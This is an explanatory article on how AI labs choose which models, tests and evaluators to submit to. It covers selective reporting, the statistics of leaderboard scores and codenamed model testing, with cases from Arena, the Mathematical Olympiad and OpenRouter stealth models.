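# Anonymous and selective submission of AI models to independent evaluations

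## How AI models come to be tested by outsiders

AI companies test their own models and also give many of them to outside organisations to test. People trust an outside score more than a company's own, but the company still has considerable control over it. A lab (any company or research group that develops models) can often decide which models to submit to which testers, under what names and how many times, and which results to make public. Anonymous submission means submitting a model under a label that hides its maker. Selective submission means submitting only the models the lab expects to do well, or choosing only the tests on which it expects them to do well. Labs have ordinary reasons for both practices, but both can lead the public to overrate a model.

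### Benchmarks, leaderboards and variants

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether the score comes from an answer key or from people's preferences. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam with fixed questions and an answer key. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their questions can leak into the text later models learn from, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers.

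A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. The best known is Arena, a website where the public submits new questions and judges the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and then took its present name. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

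*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, reports that journalists, AI companies and academics rely on these rankings. Benchmark results also influence research directions and funding. LMArena says its users' votes have changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

A lab close to releasing a model typically has several variants of it, which usually differ in the last stages of training. According to Singh and colleagues, the variants perform about equally well overall and each does better at some tasks, so choosing among them is a compromise. A clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which variant the lab releases.

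### Three routes to an outside test

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models. A submission is one model, with its settings, that an evaluator receives for one test.

Labs submit some models before releasing them. On Arena, an unreleased model appears among the others under a codename. According to the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the lab withdraws the model earlier, then sends the lab the result privately and takes the model down. Nobody has to publish the score from such a private test.

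An evaluator can also test a model that is already public, without asking the lab. It needs only the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which some labs let anyone download) or an account with the service through which the lab sells access. The lab has much less say in these tests. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, its policy is to finish and release the score. But the lab still controls a model that runs on the lab's own computers, and that model's behaviour can change without notice.

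The remaining route is a contract with a safety evaluator, in which the lab invites specialists to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. They agree on how long the specialists have, how deeply they may probe and what they may publish. The result is more likely to be a report with pass rates on particular tasks than a place in a ranking. A paid test is not necessarily a safety evaluation. Arena, which has reached an annualised run rate of $100 million, offers labs a paid service that LMArena's *New Product* describes as evaluation from real-world human feedback, but how much people like a model's answers does not show whether it is safe.

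### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Arena enters a prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models, which the platform picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Voters therefore cannot judge a model by its reputation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how such votes change over time, counts this among the site's main strengths. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name.

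Counting each model's wins would be a poor way to rank them, because a model that met weak opponents would come out too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning a vote is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the constant *e* and no 400, which changes only the units. The chances depend only on the difference between ratings, so the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every model's rating don't affect them.

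In practice, a computer works backward from the votes, searching for the ratings that would make those votes most probable. With two models, the calculation is easy to do by hand. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. With hundreds of models, the method also estimates results for pairs that were never compared. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if no one has voted on that pair. This estimate assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that no model tends to beat a generally stronger one because of some peculiarity of style.

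Until late 2023, Arena instead used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for chess players, who may improve, but most models on the site are fixed, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS (2023), the research group that then ran the site, explained in its update *Chatbot Arena* that fitting all the votes together gave much more stable ratings. In that update, LMSYS also counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

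Arena has kept changing its rating method. Since 12 May 2026 the ratings have included votes from conversations that began with a single model and that Arena then turned into a contest between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the calculation to correct for each bias. It can now also give a new model a provisional score before many people have voted, using a separate AI model that it trained on past votes to predict people's preferences. It labels this score "AutoEval" until enough human votes come in. Ratings from different months may therefore come from slightly different procedures.

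### How much of a score is luck

A test uses a limited number of questions or votes, and a different batch would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from batch to batch. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score gives a 95% interval. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new batches, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that the model would get with unlimited questions or votes.

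A pass rate, the share of tasks that a model completes, is the simplest case. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ separate tasks the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that completes 140 of 200 tasks has a pass rate of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Another model that scores 74% on a test of that size may be no better.

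This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model attempts 20 dangerous tasks and completes none, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true success rate is certain to be zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends the Wilson interval, which is more reliable at these extremes. When a model completes none of n tasks, the interval's upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 20 tasks that is 16%, so the model might still succeed as often as about one time in six.

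Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical software tool. An evaluator can ask each question several times, but ten answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of ten questions. Standard errors that allow for this can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent. Many published scores have had no error bars. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests and credited Chatbot Arena with making them popular.

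The same reasoning applies to an Arena rating, with votes in place of tasks. In the example of 640 wins in 1,000 votes, the interval on the win rate is 61% to 67%, which translates into a lead of about 78 to 123 points. LMArena's public *Arena-Rank* code calculates these intervals for all models at once. In its sample output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 and a standard error of 3.3, for an interval of 1117.61 to 1130.53.

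More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes about four times as many. A recent copy of Arena's text leaderboard shows a model with 819 votes at ±21 points, one with 4,273 at ±10 and one with 84,375 at ±3. The model with 4,273 votes was in first place with a score of 1526, but two other models had intervals that extended above 1516, the bottom of its own. Arena therefore gave it a "rank spread" of 1 to 3, the best and worst places that the intervals allow, though newspaper readers will generally hear only that it came first.

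Singh and colleagues measured this kind of luck directly. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±20, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a lab that had seen both results could have published only the 1069 with a correctly calculated interval, and readers could not have told from that interval that the score was the better of two.

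### What the lab decides

A lab that submits a model before release has six decisions to make, more or less in this order.

1. **Which model.** It can enter the version it means to release, or one or more variants.
2. **Which evaluator, and which of its tests.** Arena alone has separate leaderboards for text, search, web development, images, video and other uses.
3. **Which settings.** Many models have an effort level that controls how much work they do before answering. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 at "High" and 1,496 in the entry without that label. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same seven-point difference.
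4. **What name.** The model can go in under its own name or under a codename.
5. **How many attempts.** A lab may try once, or many times, as Meta did with the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues counted on Arena before the release of Llama 4.
6. **What to publish.** Sometimes this follows from the release itself. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so a lab that shelves a variant also keeps its score off the board.

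When an evaluator tests a public model without being asked, it makes several of these decisions instead of the developer. Under a safety contract, the developer and the evaluator divide them.

Selective submission happens early in the list and selective reporting at the end. Suppose a lab's new model chats pleasantly but writes poor code. The lab is submitting selectively if it enters the model on a chat leaderboard but not on a coding one, in which case no bad coding score exists. It is reporting selectively if it enters both, sees the coding result and announces only the chat score. Publishing the 1069 for Aya-Vision-8B without the 1052 would also have been selective reporting.

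The two cases call for different remedies. A complete list of the tests the lab took would expose the missing coding score in the second case but would show nothing wrong in the first. There, the weakness would be found only when somebody ran the coding test, which any evaluator can do once the model is public.

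## Choosing which models, tests and evaluators to enter

Selective submission and selective reporting can both mislead the public even when every published score is accurate, and readers usually cannot tell whether a missing score has an innocent explanation.

### Misleading with true numbers

Models differ in what they are good at, so the choice of benchmark can decide which of two looks better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of general ability and compared each model's actual scores with the scores its place on the scale would predict. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models fell short and Gemini models did better than predicted. Anthropic could announce a model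 with the first benchmark and Google with the second, and every figure would be correct. (As it happens, the study found no GeoBench score in the announcements of any of the eight labs it checked, Google included.)

A lab can also pick a different configuration for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. When a lab does this, each score may be genuine, but users can't get a single model that achieves all of them.

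In safety testing, by contrast, labs have an incentive to score low, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring. A lab can get a low score by entering a configuration with few tools or little time to work, or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do (called elicitation). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared labs' published reports on chemical and biological risks with the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) and found that reporting varied considerably between labs. Many reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more detail to judge whether a result came close to the model's true ability.

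Sometimes the lab supplies the test as well. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a benchmark for mental-health chatbots, warns that a company can release a model and a new benchmark together to signal that it is ahead of its competitors, and that a top score in such cases is probably partly due to the company having had the benchmark during training. Readers may not know that the lab was involved in the benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and agreed with its makers to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024 with a strong result on the benchmark.

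Few rules prevent any of this. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that AI tests have no proctors, identity checks or appeals, unlike exams for university or the bar, and that selective reporting often falls within current norms. They argue that selective reporting rewards teams with the most resources, while more cautious researchers report less than they could. Their position paper does not measure how often labs report selectively.

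### Ordinary reasons to leave a test out

The simplest reason to enter selectively is cost. According to Wohnig and colleagues, companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark. Entry fees can matter too. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for students, opened a track for AI models in 2026. Under the terms in IOAI's *AI Model Track*, non-sponsoring organisations could enter one model free and paid €25,000 for each additional one. A lab with three models would have a good financial reason to enter only one and would naturally choose the best, so the selection could flatter the lab even if it only meant to save money.

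A test may also have little to do with what the model is for. Readers learn little from the image score of a model built to write code. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Some benchmarks contain enough faulty questions that no model can reach 100%. Readers benefit when a lab replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one. *VERA-MH* accepts that a lab may fairly publish a new benchmark with a new model if the model has abilities that no earlier test covered.

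Readers can check some of these explanations. A lab can plausibly say it dropped a benchmark because it had become too easy if the lab's previous model scored 96%, but not if that model scored 60% and rivals have since reached 75%. Cost is a reasonable explanation for skipping a long test with expensive graders, but a weak one for skipping a cheap multiple-choice exam that the lab ran on all its earlier models.

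### What readers can infer from silence

Economists have studied this problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, sellers reveal almost everything they know without being legally required to.

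Suppose that model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that every lab has taken a test which measures it exactly, and that everyone knows this. If no lab published its score, readers would guess that each model was average, at 50. Any lab with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those labs publish, readers know that the remaining scores are between 0 and 50, so they lower their guess to 25. Now the labs between 25 and 50 gain by publishing, and the guess falls to 12.5. This continues until every lab with a score above 0 has a reason to publish. Sensible readers therefore treat silence as a score of 0 from the start.

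This argument holds only if labs cannot fake a result, readers notice when one is missing, and publishing has no drawback for the lab. If publishing is as bad for a lab as losing 5 points of reputation, labs that score below 10 will stay silent. A lab that scores exactly 10 would raise its standing from 5, the average of the silent labs, to 10, and the drawback would cancel that gain. But a small drawback does not explain why a lab with a good score would stay silent.

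The most important assumption here is that everyone knows the result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops it. In Dye's version, some labs have a result and others do not, and a lab without one cannot prove that it has none. A lab with a poor score can therefore withhold it and look like a lab that never took the test.

Let *p* be the share of labs that hold a result, and let *t* be the score below which they keep it to themselves. A lab at exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so *t* has to equal the average quality of all the silent labs. That group contains the labs without a result, whose average quality is 50, and the labs with a result below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. This gives

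$$t = \frac{(1-p)\times 50 + p\,\frac{t}{100}\times\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,\frac{t}{100}}$$

and solving for *t* gives

$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If half the labs hold a result, √0.5 is about 0.707, and the cut-off is 0.707/1.707, or about 41 on the 100-point scale. A count of 1,000 labs confirms this. 500 have no result and average 50, and another 207 have scores below 41.4 and average 20.7. Together these 707 silent labs average 41.4, which matches the cut-off.

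| Share of labs that hold a result | Labs with a result stay silent below | Share of all labs hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% |
| 75% | 33 | 25% |
| 90% | 24 | 22% |
| 99% | 9 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

More testing does not at first reduce the share of labs that conceal a result. When the share of labs with a result rises from half to nine in ten, about a fifth of all labs still conceal one, although the scores they conceal are lower. Concealment also harms labs that have nothing to hide. When half the labs have results, readers assume a score of 41 for any lab that publishes none, whether it is concealing a 10 or has an untested model that would have scored 80. Registration, a dated record that a test will take place, would let readers tell these two labs apart.

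Real AI tests fall at different points in this table. Any large lab can run a standard public benchmark, and readers can reasonably assume that it has, so a missing score is a bad sign when most competitors quote theirs. A private test on Arena or under a safety contract may leave no public trace, and readers can hardly guess how many results exist. A lab can also test several variants and publish only the best result, which Dye's calculation does not account for.

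### Do labs look better on the benchmarks they quote?

If labs choose benchmarks to flatter their models, or train their models to do well on them, those models should look stronger on the benchmarks that labs quote than on the ones they never mention. Ho and colleagues looked for this difference, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to build their scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

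$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. As with Arena's ratings, a computer finds the values that fit the data best, so the scale can compare models that took different tests.

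The researchers then searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of the eight had reported a score on it. Because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which left nine reported and ten unreported. They estimated every model's ability from each group separately, and repeated the estimates with different benchmarks as the fixed point linking the two scales.

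Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two to three months of progress. The researchers split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each fixed point, to test whether chance could explain the difference. The p-value is the share of these random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study therefore found no statistically significant sign that labs optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

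That is evidence against a large effect across the whole industry. It is much weaker evidence about the choices of a single lab, because the study sorted benchmarks rather than announcements. If OpenAI quotes a benchmark and Meta leaves it out because of a poor score, the benchmark still counts as reported for both. Many of the scores also came from tests by Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the study, so leaving a weak result out of an announcement would not remove it from the dataset. The dataset would not reveal a choice of flattering settings either, since the researchers kept the highest score when a model had several under different settings. They also avoided models heavily tuned for one benchmark, which is sensible for measuring general progress but excludes some of the models most likely to show the effect.

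With only nineteen benchmarks, a real effect of this size could also easily fail to reach statistical significance. The difference is small compared with a year's progress but not compared with the gaps between competitors, since the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another. A gain of 0.12 could therefore change the ranking, unless every lab gained the same amount. Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the work and employs two of its five authors. Others can repeat the analysis with the published code. A more informative version would compare the scores each lab announced with the scores outsiders later found on the benchmarks that lab had skipped.

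### What published results leave out

Researchers need good records to make that comparison, and current records are incomplete. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each result included the basic information needed to rerun the test. At least one such item was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%, and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. Readers of these results cannot tell whether the lab entered its usual configuration or an unusually strong one.

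Labs documented their own results less completely than outsiders did. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the lab and an outside party had reported a score. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic information, while the labs' records contained none of it.

For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so it is seldom possible to compare two independent figures. Many of these lone scores come from outside leaderboards rather than from the labs themselves. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, scores differed by more than the survey's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Chance accounts for some of these differences, and the threshold does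 not allow for it. On a test of 200 tasks, as in the earlier example, chance alone can move a score by 6 points.

Some of the missing details may exist in places the survey's software did not search, and the collection leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models. A survey of published results also misses any tests that labs ran but never mentioned. The system's field for a link showing that evaluators had registered a benchmark's test plan in advance was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

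### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

An entrant's freedom to stay silent can matter a great deal, as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, shows. That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Google had arranged for IMO coordinators to grade its solutions. OpenAI ran the test itself and had three former medallists grade each proof until they all agreed. If its model had solved only two problems, OpenAI could have said nothing, and outsiders would not have known that it had tried.

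OpenAI had a practical reason for not joining an official arrangement with the IMO, according to its researcher Noam Brown. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited the company to take part in a version that used Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody offered it that option. His account appears in the commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

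Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, wrote that an AI tool's measured ability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources it gets and how people report its results. Tao asked readers to imagine a human team competing under different rules. The team leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, allow textbooks and the internet, let the students work together, or steer them towards promising approaches. All six students might attempt each problem, with the leader submitting only the best solution. If no solution is good enough, the leader "silently withdraws from the competition without their participation ever being noted". Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these. Tao therefore advised against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless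 someone other than the competing teams had set the test conditions. Tao said the warning was not about any particular result, and declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the entrants had not disclosed beforehand.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points but said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the computing power used and any human involvement. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader at the event called any claim that AI solutions had been "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best. The grader argued that a check by a few individual coordinators was very different from a process that all the IMO's officials had endorsed.

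Even if other labs withdrew silently, both labs published their proofs, and a correct proof shows that the model solved that problem at least once, however many other attempts failed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* makes a similar point: almost no high-school student would solve even one of these problems with most of the help on Tao's list, so the objections mainly affect comparisons between models. But the announcements don't show how reliably AI models could solve such problems in July 2025, because readers don't know how many labs tried or how often.

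Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing models that are already public. MathArena gave the 2025 IMO problems to released models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The labs could not withdraw those models from the test. But MathArena could not test the experimental models behind the two gold-medal scores, because neither had been released.

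Arrangements for AI entrants were tighter in 2026. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA News, reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to send their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading within a time limit. One entrant, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), said human intervention was forbidden. Xiaohongshu and Huawei both announced perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that Xiaohongshu's winning model was the lightest of a family of three.

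These rules address several of Tao's concerns, including extra time and human help. They do not by themselves prevent a lab from withdrawing silently, because that would require a public list of everyone who entered. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a lab that says nothing did badly or never took part. The first two labs to announce had perfect scores, which fits Grossman and Milgrom's prediction that the best results come out first. The contest is also becoming less useful as a benchmark. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. A lab may therefore skip a later IMO because it has nothing to prove there.

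The International Olympiad in Informatics's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) record that a committee member cited the "immense backlash" over AI companies at the IMO as a warning, with lack of transparency among the main concerns. The AI olympiad's rules for its new track (IOAI, 2026) require each organisation to declare whether its model used the internet, outside tools, several agents working together or human-written prompts. Every entry runs in the same scoring environment, with at most 50 submissions per problem, and all models appear on one leaderboard. An organisation can still choose which model to enter, but it has much less freedom to choose the conditions.

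### What to state about tests left out

A lab does not have to take every test, but it can tell readers enough to interpret the gaps. A release announcement should cover:

- each benchmark that the lab reported for its previous model and has now dropped, with the reason and the last score;
- each major benchmark that its competitors report and it does not, with a note of whether it ran the test;
- any outside evaluation that it began and then stopped, or whose result it is withholding;
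- whether all the published scores come from the model that customers will use, with the same settings, and where they do not, which scores differ.

A lab needs to say whether it did not run a test or ran it and is not publishing the score, because Dye's result depends on readers being unable to tell the two apart. A lab with security reasons for withholding the details of a biological-weapons test can still disclose that the test took place. For tests of dangerous abilities, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that labs also publish in advance examples of results that would make them think a model substantially riskier than expected. They could revise these examples as they learned more.

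A lab could falsely deny having run a test, but this is riskier than staying silent because an employee, an evaluator or a leaked document could later expose the lie.

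## Testing a model under a codename

A lab can stay silent even more easily when nobody knows it took part. It can test an unfinished model on thousands of users under a codename and decide later whether to claim it. Several codenamed models became famous in 2026 before the public knew who had made them.

### Four kinds of anonymity

People call four different arrangements "anonymous", and only some of them make a test fairer.

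Arena uses blind voting for every model, so the person judging the answers doesn't see the models' names. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

A codename hides the lab from the public, but whether it also prevents bias in the test depends on the platform. Arena's voters already judge blind, so showing the real name after the vote would change little, and the codename mainly keeps the lab's plans secret. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, developers pick each model by name, so only a codename stops them from judging it by its maker.

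An evaluator might also not know whose model it is testing, though this seems to be rare. LMArena works directly with the companies behind its codenamed models, and Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenAI offered OpenRouter the chance to try an unreleased model. An evaluator that didn't know the labs couldn't favour a client, but it also couldn't tell whether ten codenames came from ten labs or from one. It can get much of the same protection against favouritism by letting one employee hold the list of labs while the people who calculate the scores see only codenames.

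The link between codename and lab can stay secret permanently, even after the lab releases the model, and this secrecy protects only the lab. Arena lists a released model under its official name, which doesn't reveal its earlier codename. In the 2024 version of Arena's policy, LMSYS said that the voting data it shared would label models "anonymous" if they had never been on the leaderboard. Researchers using that data could see that a model had lost, but not which lab had made it.

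### The 2026 cases

In April 2025, OpenRouter opened a codenamed model, Quasar Alpha, to all its users for the first time. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) described it as an early version of a lab's forthcoming model and asked users for feedback. Eleven days later, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) announced that Quasar Alpha and a second codenamed model, Optimus Alpha, had been test versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenRouter immediately shut off access to both, so nobody could repeat a test on them.

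The best-known cases of 2026 came from Chinese companies.

| Codename | First appeared | Turned out to be | Who revealed it, and when | What stayed visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter, 6 February | Zhipu's GLM-5 | Zhipu, five days later | Its page, with a note of the link |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter, 11 March | An early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi, 18–19 March | Its page, with a link to the released model |
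| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis, about 7 April | Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba, 10 April | Its leaderboard entry, under the same name |
| Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter, April | Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash | Ant Group, 21 April | Its page, with a link to the released model |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter, 20 August | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu, 26 August | Its page, with the maker's name added |

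Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens (word fragments) on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Kilo, a coding tool that offered the model, told its users at the launch that it could not name the lab. Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own five days after it appeared, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Kilo then shared the news in *The Secret is Out* and offered free access to GLM-5.

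Many people took Hunter Alpha for the next big model from DeepSeek, a better-known Chinese lab. LabIndex's *MiMo-V2-Pro* dates Xiaomi's admission that the model was its own to 18–19 March. On its launch page, Xiaomi called Hunter Alpha an early internal test build and said that another week of work had significantly improved its handling of long inputs and its stability as an agent. Users' scores for Hunter Alpha therefore apply to an earlier version than the one Xiaomi released. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) still describes the model as an early version.

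HappyHorse is the only one of the five that became known through a blind vote. Artificial Analysis, an evaluator, runs a leaderboard on which users compare videos without knowing which models made them. According to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), HappyHorse led on 8 April with 1,355 points (±11) from 5,062 samples, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was second with 1,273 (±8). Chance can't plausibly explain an 82-point lead. The leaderboard listed the creator only as "HappyHorse". Two days later, according to Blockport's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings*, the team opened an account on X and named Alibaba as its owner, and Alibaba's main account reposted the message. The model kept its name, so readers could easily connect the old score with Alibaba.

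Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) reports that the model was still in a closed trial when Alibaba acknowledged it as its own. Arena would have kept such a model off its public leaderboard until the public could use it. It is unclear what rules Artificial Analysis applies to anonymous entries, or whether it knew the model was Alibaba's.

The codename Elephant Alpha was in use only briefly. When Ant Group launched Ling-2.6-flash, it confirmed the model's link to Elephant Alpha and said daily use under the codename had reached 100 billion tokens. OpenRouter's *Elephant Alpha* page gives the date of the reveal and directs visitors to the official version.

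Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has also claimed Ox Alpha. The model was used more than twice as much as DeepSeek on OpenRouter while its maker was still unknown, and Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that it was a new GLM model, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. Zhipu also released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, so outsiders can run their own tests on the released model. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now opens with the maker's name, but on 5 November OpenRouter's general list of codenamed models, *Stealth*, still described the maker as having chosen to remain anonymous.

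The old OpenRouter pages preserve much less than a leaderboard entry does. They describe the model and can show how much people used it, but the scores users measured are scattered across social media and blogs.

The four companies behind these five models also had successes to claim. Other codenames have stayed unexplained for longer. OpenRouter listed Owl Alpha on 28 April, and a list from mid-June or later still named no maker. Crouton Alpha appeared on 3 November and was still unclaimed on 5 November, by which time it had processed about a trillion tokens. Users can't tell whether a silent lab has given up on its model or just hasn't launched it yet.

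### What a codename is good for

A company's reputation distorts how people judge its models. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (GeekPark, 极客公园, 2026), a Chinese overview of these cases, explains that some users give a famous company's model extra chances while others refuse to try it. Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, similarly said that the Quasar Alpha test was meant to show OpenRouter and the lab how people would use and rate a model without knowing who had made it.

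A codename hides a model's identity only until people guess it. Two days after Pony Alpha appeared, the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) listed GLM-5 as a candidate because OpenAI and Anthropic had just released models and GLM-5 was due that month. The research firm CTGT sent Ox Alpha text in Thai, Arabic, Korean and other scripts and counted how many tokens the model split it into. All eleven counts matched Zhipu's GLM-5 family, and CTGT published the match two days before Zhipu commented publicly.

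Such fingerprints can mislead. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) describes a tool by the developer unclecode that matched Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3 on six of nine probes. The tool's documentation warns that a match proves shared infrastructure, not that the models are the same, since a lab can run two different models on the same systems. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rival analysis that pointed to Microsoft. A wrong guess may do more harm than knowing the real developer. For example, users who believed that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek were judging a Xiaomi model by DeepSeek's reputation.

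Testing under a codename also gives a lab feedback while it can still act on it. A benchmark shows whether a model can solve set problems, but developers using it in a real code base find out whether it stalls halfway through a long task. Many labs learn this from previews under their own names, but a codename lets a lab show rough work without risking its reputation, which may make it willing to test sooner. The lab would keep most of this advantage even if it had to acknowledge the test after releasing the finished model.

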